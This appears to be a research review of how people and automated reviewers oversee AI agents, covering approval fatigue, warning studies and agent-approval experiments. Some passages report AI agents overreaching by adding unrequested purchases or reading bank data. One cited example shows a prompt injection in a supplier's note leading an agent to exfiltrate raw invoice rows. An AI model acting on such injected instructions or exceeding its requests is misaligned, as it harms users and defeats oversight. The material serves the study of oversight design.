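In the simulated 16-step task, confirming took 10 seconds, inspecting took 3 seconds per step and redoing took 10 seconds per step. With these times, the best gap between checks is about 4 steps at 91% accuracy, 12 at 99% and 39 at 99.9%. An agent that makes a hundredth as many mistakes can go ten times as long between checks. For the London trip, 99.9% accuracy would mean about eight checkpoints instead of 300 confirmation prompts.

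This counts only time, and it assumes that the agent can redo any step. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket in step 4, a check after step 5 comes too late, however reliable the agent is. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action. Even when the agent can return to an earlier state, doing so may not solve the problem. In the study of failed runs, Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 cases. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again, so someone would have had to change that too.

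### When people miss the mistake

The checkpoint model also assumes that people notice a mistake when they look and can find where it began. The first eight participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of their 40 trials. Two of these trials involved hotel bookings, where it wasn't clear what counted as wrong because the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. In the other three, all in Overcooked, participants saw that the result was wrong but couldn't find the first mistake because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

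Missing a mistake at a checkpoint can be worse than not checking. In the model, everything before a passed check counts as correct, so at the next check the user would start looking after the point where the mistake happened. More checks give the user more chances to notice a mistake, but also more chances to approve one and exclude it from later searches.

Approval fatigue makes such misses more likely, as experiments on approving agents' actions have found. The following model of it is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the user catches a bad action 90% of the time at the first prompt, and that each prompt reduces the catch rate by 2% of its current value. The rate at prompt n is then:

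0.9 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹

After 34 prompts, the catch rate has halved. Suppose also that the agent can rank the 300 actions of the London trip by risk, though imperfectly, and asks about the k riskiest. These include a share 1 − 0.95ᵏ of the bad actions, so each additional prompt covers fewer bad actions than the one before. If the bad actions are equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of prompts, the share that the user stops is the share covered by prompts multiplied by the average catch rate over all k prompts.

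| Number of prompts | Bad actions covered | Average catch rate | Bad actions stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 19% | 87% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 82% | 33% |
| 37 | 85% | 64% | 54% |
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 39% |
| 300 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The user stops the most bad actions with about 37 prompts. Beyond that, more prompts cover few new bad actions but make the user less attentive to the ones already covered. Asking about all 300 actions protects the user slightly less than asking about the four riskiest. If each prompt reduced the catch rate by only 1%, the best number of prompts would be just under 50. Counting the time prompts take would lower the best number.

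The result depends on the agent's ability to rank actions. If the agent chose at random which actions to ask about, each prompt would be equally likely to concern a bad action. Extra prompts would never reduce the number of bad actions stopped, but they would eventually add little, since 100 random prompts would stop 13% of bad actions and all 300 would stop 15%. An unnecessary prompt does harm only when it takes attention away from a later, more important one, so leaving prompts out is more valuable when the agent ranks actions well.

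Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found the same pattern in a simulation with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them risky. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught everything at first, but after a set number of reviews its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When this fatigue began after 25 reviews, the best policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when every action was sent. The best share to send would probably be much lower in ordinary use, where most actions are harmless.

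*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a person whose accuracy improves during a short warm-up, then falls towards a minimum as work accumulates. Its system decides whether a person or a model should classify each image, accounting for how giving the person an image now will make them less accurate later. It did better than methods that assume constant accuracy, but again with simulated people. All three models also leave out recovery within a session, so they can't be used to tell whether a ten-minute break would be better than removing ten prompts.

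### Learning when to stop asking

So far, each answer has applied only to the work the user was asked about. If an agent can reuse answers in similar situations, it may need to ask less often as it gains experience. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when an agent can ask less often without a serious loss of safety.

At each step in the paper's model, an agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through the whole task safely. The agent should do nearly as well as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

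In general, an agent can't both ask its mentor rarely and reliably avoid catastrophe. Suppose the agent's possible situations fall into many groups, and an answer about one group reveals nothing about the others. If the groups greatly outnumber the questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and a constant share of its guesses will be wrong. Each wrong guess may carry only a tiny risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain, even if the mentor would have avoided it completely. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, this happens to any agent that asks on a share of steps that shrinks to zero.

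The result changes under two main conditions. The first is that the mentor's advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar case, the added risk must be at most proportional to the difference between the two cases. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn from examples. In one version of the proof, the situations must also be random enough that an adversary can't choose each one exactly.

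Under these conditions, the agent can learn a policy from the mentor's answers and follow it in familiar situations. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and whenever the current situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the action the agent proposes. The share of steps on which the agent asks and its extra risk compared with the mentor then both approach zero.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this from avoiding catastrophe to doing the task well when actions can have permanent effects. In their result, the share of steps with a question shrinks at least as fast as a constant times:

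T^(−1/(2n + 2))

Here T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The decline can be very slow. Leaving constants aside, an agent that has taken a million steps would have asked on 10% of them if n is 2, and on 53% if n is 10. With ten dimensions, it would need 10²² steps to get down to 10%. The researchers also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, and they do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

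The mentor in these models never gets tired. Asking at ten percent of a million steps means 100,000 questions, and a human mentor's answers would probably become unreliable long before then. The models also include no penalty for the burden of each question, beyond the goal of asking less often. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) adds an explicit penalty for each call to an expert, but still assumes the expert is always correct.

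An agent could ask fewer questions if it started with a record of earlier decisions, which Plaut and colleagues expect would improve their results considerably. If that record were the user's past bookings, the agent could ask only about choices they don't cover, such as whether to pay for a non-refundable ticket when the meeting might still move.

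## Field studies of warnings, permissions and alerts before AI agents

Browsers, phones and hospital computers have recorded people's answers to millions of prompts, far more than any experiment could collect. However, the records seldom show which answers were right.

### Browser warnings

A browser warns its user before opening a site on a list of known malware or phishing sites (phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords). It also shows an SSL warning when it can't confirm that the connection is private and leads to the right site. This can mean that somebody is intercepting the connection, but more often the site's owner has let a security certificate expire or made a mistake in the settings.

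*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how people responded to 25.4 million of these warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows how often users clicked through, meaning they dismissed the warning and opened the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings are almost always correct, so ideally nobody would click through them. Most people in the field didn't, although earlier laboratory studies had suggested that users ignore nearly all warnings. In one of those laboratory studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

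The 70.2% clickthrough rate for Chrome's SSL warning is harder to judge, because many of those warnings were false alarms. But people decided quickly. Of those who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings.

Users were quickest with the most common error, an unknown certificate issuer, and clicked through it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt consider this consistent with fatigue, but they also mention another possible reason. A site with an unknown issuer triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular users expect it, whereas an expired certificate surprises them.

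### Why Firefox users turned back more often

The Firefox figure for SSL warnings is based on only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions. Even so, the gap of 37 percentage points between Firefox and Chrome needs explaining. Firefox required three clicks to get past the warning and Chrome required one, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because people who have decided to proceed mostly keep clicking. In a later experiment with a copy of Firefox's warning, 98% of those who made the first click also made the second.

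In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to different warnings and recorded 130,754 responses. Replacing Chrome's warning with a copy of Firefox's reduced click-throughs from 67.9% to 56.1%, or 12 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. Firefox also showed a final dialog with technical details, where about 15% of users turned back. Adding it might have accounted for another 8 points, so design explains between a third and a half of the gap.

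Changing the images and colours in browser warnings had almost no effect on how many users clicked through them. When the researchers added an image of a policeman, a criminal or a red traffic light to Chrome's warning, click-through rates stayed between 66.5% and 68.9%. Removing the human figure from the copy of Firefox's warning, or redoing it in Google's colours, changed the rate by less than half a percentage point.

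Another part of the gap comes from how each browser stored decisions. By default, Firefox permanently stored a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again. Suppose someone turns back at the warning for one faulty site and visits another nine times. Both browsers record one refusal, but Firefox records one click-through, a rate of 50%, while Chrome records nine, a rate of 90%.

In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt varied how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to override a warning. They studied 1.6 million warnings and measured a "regret rate", the share of cases in which someone who had overridden a warning heeded it when it reappeared.

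| Chrome remembers the decision for | Warnings heeded | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One browser session | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

When people see fewer warnings, they can heed a larger share of them without reading any more carefully. Under the session policy, users heed 56 of every 100 warnings and override 44. If Chrome remembers the answer and so leaves out 25 of the overridden warnings, users heed 56 of the remaining 75, or about 75%. The experiment shows that remembering answers usefully removes prompts people would have dismissed anyway, but it can't show that their attention recovered.

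Chrome adopted the one-week policy in 2015. For agents, the equivalent is a standing rule that expires. The regret rate measures one drawback of leaving such a rule in place. The longer Chrome remembered a decision, the more often people chose differently when asked again.

### Habituation

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. It can occur even when every warning is right, unlike the false-alarm effect, in which people trust a warning less because earlier ones were wrong. A single false alarm can reduce trust.

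Brain imaging suggests that people start to habituate to security dialogs almost at once. In an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which Weinberger and Felt describe, people viewed the dialogs in a scanner. Visual processing of a dialog fell after a single exposure and had dropped sharply after thirteen.

Vance and colleagues followed the process for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), using brain imaging and eye-tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but recovered at least partly between days. The fatigue models described earlier do not include this recovery, so they may overstate the harm from prompts spread over several days. Attention declined much less when the warnings changed appearance each time they were shown. In a subsequent three-week field experiment with permission warnings on phones, people who saw the changing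 warnings continued to heed them more often than people who saw the standard ones.

The decline may also spread from one kind of message to another. Vance, Eargle and colleagues, in *The Fog of Warnings*, argue that people used to everyday notifications may respond less to security warnings as well. If so, users may already be less responsive when an agent shows its first confirmation prompt of the day.

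Whether a new look restores attention therefore depends on what changes and how often. Constant variation slows habituation, at least for three weeks. A single redesign can also have a large effect, but probably for a different reason. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a new Chrome warning that showed the safe choice as a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one, a plain link, behind the word "Advanced". In a field experiment, the redesign raised the share of warnings heeded from 31% to 58%. After its release to all users, the share rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

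An improvement caused by novelty should have faded. Most users saw at most one SSL warning a month, so they had little chance to get used to either version. They also didn't understand the new version much better. When asked what might happen if they ignored the error while checking email, 49% of those shown the new text chose the correct answer from two options, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 38% for the old text. Putting the new text in the old design raised the share of warnings heeded by only about one percentage point.

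The redesign steered people towards the safe choice without explaining it. That works for a browser because turning back is nearly always the cautious option. An agent's designer usually can't tell which answer to steer towards, because refusing to buy a ticket the user wanted is also a mistake.

### Phone and website permissions

When a user installed an app, early versions of Android, Google's phone software, listed everything the app would be able to access. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied this screen by surveying 308 users online and watching another 25 install apps on their own phones.

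About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people in the laboratory analysis, ten had never noticed that the screen listed permissions. Three others volunteered that they used to look but had stopped, which is unsurprising because about 90% of apps triggered the warning.

Comprehension was also low, with only 3% of survey respondents answering all three questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one, though about half of all answers included at least one correct choice. The screen itself caused some mistakes. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought the permission let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

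Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of an app's permissions. Many people also relied on other users' judgment. In the survey, 71% had looked at reviews before their last download, and some laboratory participants used reviews to find out whether an app's permissions were reasonable.

Android 6.0 replaced the list with separate run-time requests, which appear when an app first needs something, such as the microphone. In *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017), Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues followed 157 people for six weeks. Participants granted 84% of requests, refusing 10% of calendar requests and 23% of microphone requests. Many based the decision on whether the app should need the permission, which is easier to judge while using the app. Participants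 were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they granted.

When the researchers asked again at the end of the study, participants were not at all comfortable with 29% of the cases they were shown. This figure doesn't measure how often they had changed their minds, because the later questions described specific consequences, such as an app being able to see the user's pictures, and included apps installed before the study began.

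The two studies also measured different things, so they can't show that run-time requests raised attention above 17%. Run-time requests certainly did let users refuse one permission and keep the app. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), a larger study of 1,719 people in ten countries and regions, found that refusals were about half as common when the app gave a reason for its request. Reasons can inform people, but they may also simply persuade them to accept.

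One approval at first use may not cover later uses, because a person can want an app to have a permission while they are using a map but not an hour later. In an earlier study that Bonné and colleagues describe, 36 people saw screenshots of the moments when apps had collected their data, and wanted to block about a third of those accesses.

Websites also ask for permissions, and desktop users mostly don't answer. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, analysed 28 days of data from more than 100 million installations of Chrome. Users ignored 43% of permission prompts, dismissed 34%, allowed 15% and denied 9%. Users allowed about two-thirds of requests for the camera or microphone but only about one in eight for notifications. When a site asked for location within five seconds of a click or keystroke on the page, users allowed it 27% of the time, compared with 9% otherwise.

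Ignoring a website's prompt isn't necessarily careless, because the site gets no access unless the user agrees. Android's dialog covers the app until the user responds, and saying yes is often the easiest way to continue. People also choose their apps more deliberately than the websites they visit, so design can't explain the whole difference between 84% and 15%. But design does determine what happens when someone isn't paying attention, and designers can deny access by default.

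Phone permissions are only partly comparable to agent confirmations because a phone has a fixed list of permissions, which a patient user could eventually learn. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Let the Agent Do It?* that coding agents can ask about commands they select as the task unfolds, so the user must also judge whether each command fits the task.

### Clinical alerts

Prescribing software in hospitals and clinics warns doctors about allergies, unsafe doses and drugs that interact badly. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts too, even though they are experts and a mistake can injure a patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly et al., 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%.

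Medical records let reviewers check afterward whether an override was justified. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode 53%. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about patients with kidney problems. The allergy alerts were mostly unnecessary and doctors were right to dismiss them, but the same habit was dangerous with kidney alerts.

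By these figures, doctors accepted about 47 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode 28 and wrongly overrode 25. If all the accepted alerts were warranted, then 72 alerts mattered and doctors heeded 47 of them, a catch rate of roughly 65%. The real rate is probably lower, since some of the accepted alerts must have been unnecessary.

Interrupting doctors only for serious problems seems to help. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared a hospital that sorted alerts by severity with one that showed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital's software didn't let doctors proceed without removing the conflict, so the 100% isn't evidence that they paid attention. The hospitals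 may also have differed in other ways.

An alert that is hard to override can cause harm when it is a false alarm. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010), Strom and colleagues report a randomised trial of an alert that almost completely prevented doctors from prescribing an antibiotic together with the blood thinner warfarin. Doctors gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed.

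### Cookie banners

Websites use cookie banners to ask visitors for permission to store data on their devices, often to track them for advertising. Few prompts appear as often or have as little to do with why the visitor came, and the company asking usually benefits if the visitor agrees.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), a study of consent banners under the EU's data protection law, Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people different banners during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Removing it presumably didn't change what people wanted, so many of those who agreed were choosing the quickest way to the page. The sample was small, but in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz and colleagues also found large effects of design among more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping site.

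Legiscope, a company that sells privacy-compliance software, estimated in 2024 that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year on cookie banners. It calculated this figure rather than measuring it, assuming that each person sees about 1,020 banners a year and spends five seconds on each, or 85 minutes in total. If people take two seconds per banner, the total falls by more than half.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed reducing repeated consent requests as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. People could set their preferences once, for example in the browser, and websites would have to respect them. A site that received a refusal could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months. Like Chrome, sites would remember the answer and ask again only after some time. This would also stop them from repeatedly asking people who say no until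 they give in. The proposal will become law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### When ignoring prompts is rational

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often making a sensible choice. The advice protects them from a rare loss, but following it takes time every day. Almost every certificate warning that users see is a false alarm.

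Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read. A person who reads them all spends 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, for each dangerous prompt. If their time is worth $20 an hour, that is about $28. Reading every prompt is worthwhile only if the average dangerous one would cause a loss of more than $28, assuming the reader recognises them all. If they recognise only half, the average loss must exceed $56.

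Ignoring the prompts is therefore rational when the possible loss is trivial, but not when the risk is a non-refundable ticket for $1,140, even if each prompt is just as unlikely to matter. People usually have to read a prompt to find out what is at stake, and by then they have already spent the five seconds. They may reasonably stop reading because the hundred prompts they remember were harmless, and then lose a lot on the next one.

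Designers can reduce this burden by removing harmless prompts. If the software could leave out 980 of them and keep the dangerous one, the reader would spend 100 seconds per danger instead of 83 minutes. Malware warnings come close to this ideal, since nearly all of them are correct, and users heeded more than 90% of Firefox's. This fits Herley's account as well as the view that people care about security, because a warning that is rare and usually right is worth the time it takes.

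Habituation does not explain every bad decision. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after they had met a real warning. Their many reasons for heeding or ignoring it depended on the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. Harbach found that 73% of people who allowed a website's request gave at least one reason connected to what the site did or whether they trusted it. However, only about 1% of those invited to Harbach's survey took part, and people who answer a pop-up survey probably also read other pop-ups.

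### What a click can't reveal

Browser data record what people clicked, but not whether there was an attack. Suppose that one of every 1,000 SSL warnings in Chrome is genuine, and that users click through 702 and heed 298. The catch rate is 100% if the genuine warning is among the 298 and zero if it is among the 702, but the overall click-through rate is the same either way. To distinguish the two cases, somebody has to check the decisions afterwards, as in the doctors' chart reviews.

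A refusal is also hard to interpret. Someone who turns back from a warning may have understood the danger, or may have been distracted and tried again later in another browser. Felt and colleagues could not measure how many people retried in another browser after Chrome hid the link for proceeding, so some of the improvement from 37% to 62% may come from frustrated visitors to harmless sites.

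## Experiments in which people approve an AI agent's actions

The largest experiment in which people approved an agent's actions produced the 13.6% catch rate used for the inattentive user in the ticket example.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment and announces that an automated reviewer will by default replace most confirmation prompts in the company's coding agent. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

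The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
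| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the reviewer and a person, the two would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone. Adding the person would therefore have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

People also rarely caught the commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the reviewer's 116 misses. Commands that the reviewer wrongly classifies as harmless apparently tend to look harmless to people too.

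The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's stayed the same. The testers' decline is roughly a loss of 2% of the current rate with each prompt. The earlier fatigue model of the London trip used the same rate of decline but started at a catch rate of 90%. Starting at 17%, the best schedule, about 37 prompts, would stop only 10% of the bad actions instead of 54%.

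Even early in the session, people approved five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the misses. Some testers may already have had the habit of approving from earlier work. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who saw 50 prompts before it may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

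The testers had little reason to read carefully. The code wasn't theirs, and some may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment, as participants in the early laboratory studies of browser warnings did. A programmer connected to a live customer database would probably read more carefully. The experiment also tested only commands that were clearly harmful in themselves, so it can't show how well people or the reviewer would catch an ordinary command that the user didn't want, such as an email to the wrong client.

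Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gives no false-alarm rate from this experiment for either the testers or the reviewer. That omission matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The blogger Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constantly asking people for approval doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that the reviewer still let 11% of the commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

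The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that more attentive testers might narrow it considerably and still not close it. But the 13.6% comes from these testers and these commands, and other experiments have found much higher rates.

### Everyday actions and standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant tidied their inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were needed for the day's requests and seven were overreach, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading the user's bank transactions.

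One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions in advance, so eight ran automatically and participants decided on the other ten. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

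| | Approve every action | Model refers doubtful actions | Own standing rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share approved when shown overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The people who set their own rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because most of their rules left each decision to them. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. Under these rules, participants had to decide on 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions themselves, and they approved 133. The "never" rules blocked 31 of the rest, and the "allow" rules let the other 15 through.

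A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't know what the rule would block when they set it. In other categories, "never" rules blocked a total of 11 actions that the day's requests required.

It is less clear why this group approved so much more than the others when shown the same actions. The people most opposed to an action could rule it out in advance, so those who still saw the prompt were probably more willing to approve it. However, this can't explain the 39.6%, which includes the automatic blocks. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan could not test this. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups.

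The rules didn't save much time either. Participants who set rules spent about 129 seconds in total, 31 setting them and 98 answering prompts, compared with 142 seconds for people who approved everything. This difference could be due to chance. Over a longer period the setup time would matter less, but "ask" rules would keep producing prompts.

The experiment also departed from random assignment. The software randomly assigned the people who made the first 100 submissions, but Yan then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. After exclusions, 19 of its 35 members came from this second round. When Yan repeated the analysis without them, the group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve each action, compared with 20 points less in the full sample. The later recruits therefore didn't create the result, although without them the group had only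 16 people. In the full sample, the smaller gap between the standing rules and the model was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

"Overreach blocked" is also an imperfect measure of how often people catch unwanted actions, because Yan defined overreach by what the user had requested, and people can reasonably accept a helpful action they didn't request. Of the participants asked to approve or reject every action, 88% allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call raises the share of overreach they blocked from 60% to 68%. Other approvals seem less considered. Participants in the standing-rules group approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind they had said minutes earlier the assistant should never take, though seeing the actual case may have changed their minds.

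### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

When people had to approve or reject every action, they stopped about 60% of the bad ones in Yan's experiment but under 14% in Anthropic's. Yan's participants read that their job was to supervise the assistant, then answered 18 prompts in plain language, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study and had to judge technical commands, sometimes after more than 50 other prompts.

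Bad actions were also common in Yan's experiment, at seven out of 18, so someone who had just refused one had reason to look for the next. Anthropic's testers met only one planted danger per session. Because the two studies differed in all these ways at once, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

The automated reviewers also differed, stopping 89% of bad actions in one experiment and 54% in Yan's. Yan's figure was lower because the model flagged all seven overreach actions but then asked the participants, who approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 actions the user needed, including the requested ride to the airport, for a false-alarm rate of 27%. Asking the participants instead let 97% of the needed actions go ahead.

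The same calculation applies to Anthropic's experiment. If the reviewer had referred the 937 commands it flagged to the testers, and they had answered as before, they would have stopped only 137 instead of all of them. The testers might have read more carefully with fewer prompts, but even at the 17% rate from early in their sessions, they would have stopped only about 160.

In practice, Claude Code combines both arrangements. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. The 89% therefore measures how often the reviewer blocks an action, and the protection is weaker wherever a user can overrule the reviewer without reading the request.

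### What the prompt shows

Even an attentive person can't stop a bad action if the approval prompt doesn't show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so the user can recognise the problem only by connecting the request with earlier steps.

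Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every participant judged 12 proposed actions. Half of the actions were malicious, and some of those were harmful only in combination with earlier steps.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
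| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last version quoted the user's restriction, showed that the attachment contained data from the raw invoice rows, and highlighted the steps that had put it there. It did not indicate whether sending the file would break the restriction.

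Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the action's consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the estimated effect was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the plausible range was from about 20 points fewer to 4 points more. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps with either version.

Fuller prompts also made people refuse more harmless actions, which matters when dangerous actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous and people respond at the same rates as in the experiment. With the short description, they would stop four or five of the dangerous actions and refuse about 82 harmless ones. With the fullest prompt, they would stop seven or eight, refuse about 140, and spend nearly five hours longer answering. The fullest prompt is therefore better suited to a few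 consequential actions, such as sending a file outside the company, than to every command.

The real rates would probably be worse, because participants saw a malicious proposal half the time and so had reason to expect one. The consequence statements in the experiment were also always correct. In a separate test, the software that would write them detected only 89% of violations, so in practice some prompts would falsely reassure the user. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with an interface that helped people find errors in an agent's log faster but also increased their false confidence.

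### Approving a plan

A plan shows how the steps fit together, and the user has to read it only once, before the agent acts. Users also seem to take plans more seriously than individual requests, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests. But a rejected plan may just need a change, so these figures don't show that people are better at finding faults in plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared the two kinds of approval. The researchers gave 248 people an assistant for six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action before it ran, some could do both, and some neither. The table shows the average share of tasks with a correct result.

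| | Agent acts alone | User checks each action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent plans alone | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

The overall differences were not statistically reliable, but the results for individual tasks show why involving people helped only sometimes. On average, editing worsened each of the three plans that were already correct. For an alarm-setting task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not check the actions.

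One flawed plan put two currency transactions into a single step, which led the agent to skip one of them. Letting people edit the plan raised the task's success rate from zero to 10–13%, so most people still didn't repair the fault. In the groups that couldn't edit, 79–97% of people trusted each of the three flawed plans to produce a correct result.

For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often picked an unsuitable itinerary while carrying out the plan. Approving the plan couldn't have prevented this mistake, because the agent made it afterwards. Checking each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%.

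The assistant in this experiment used GPT-3.5, which was far less capable than the models of late 2026, so its success rates are of historical interest. But plausible mistakes are still hard to find in better plans, and an edit is more likely to do harm because more of the plans are already right.

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) studied plan approval with much stronger coding agents. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager. They used the normal plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for one feature and Waypoint for the other. Waypoint highlights the plan's assumptions and main decisions, adds tests for each stage, and lets developers comment on specific passages.

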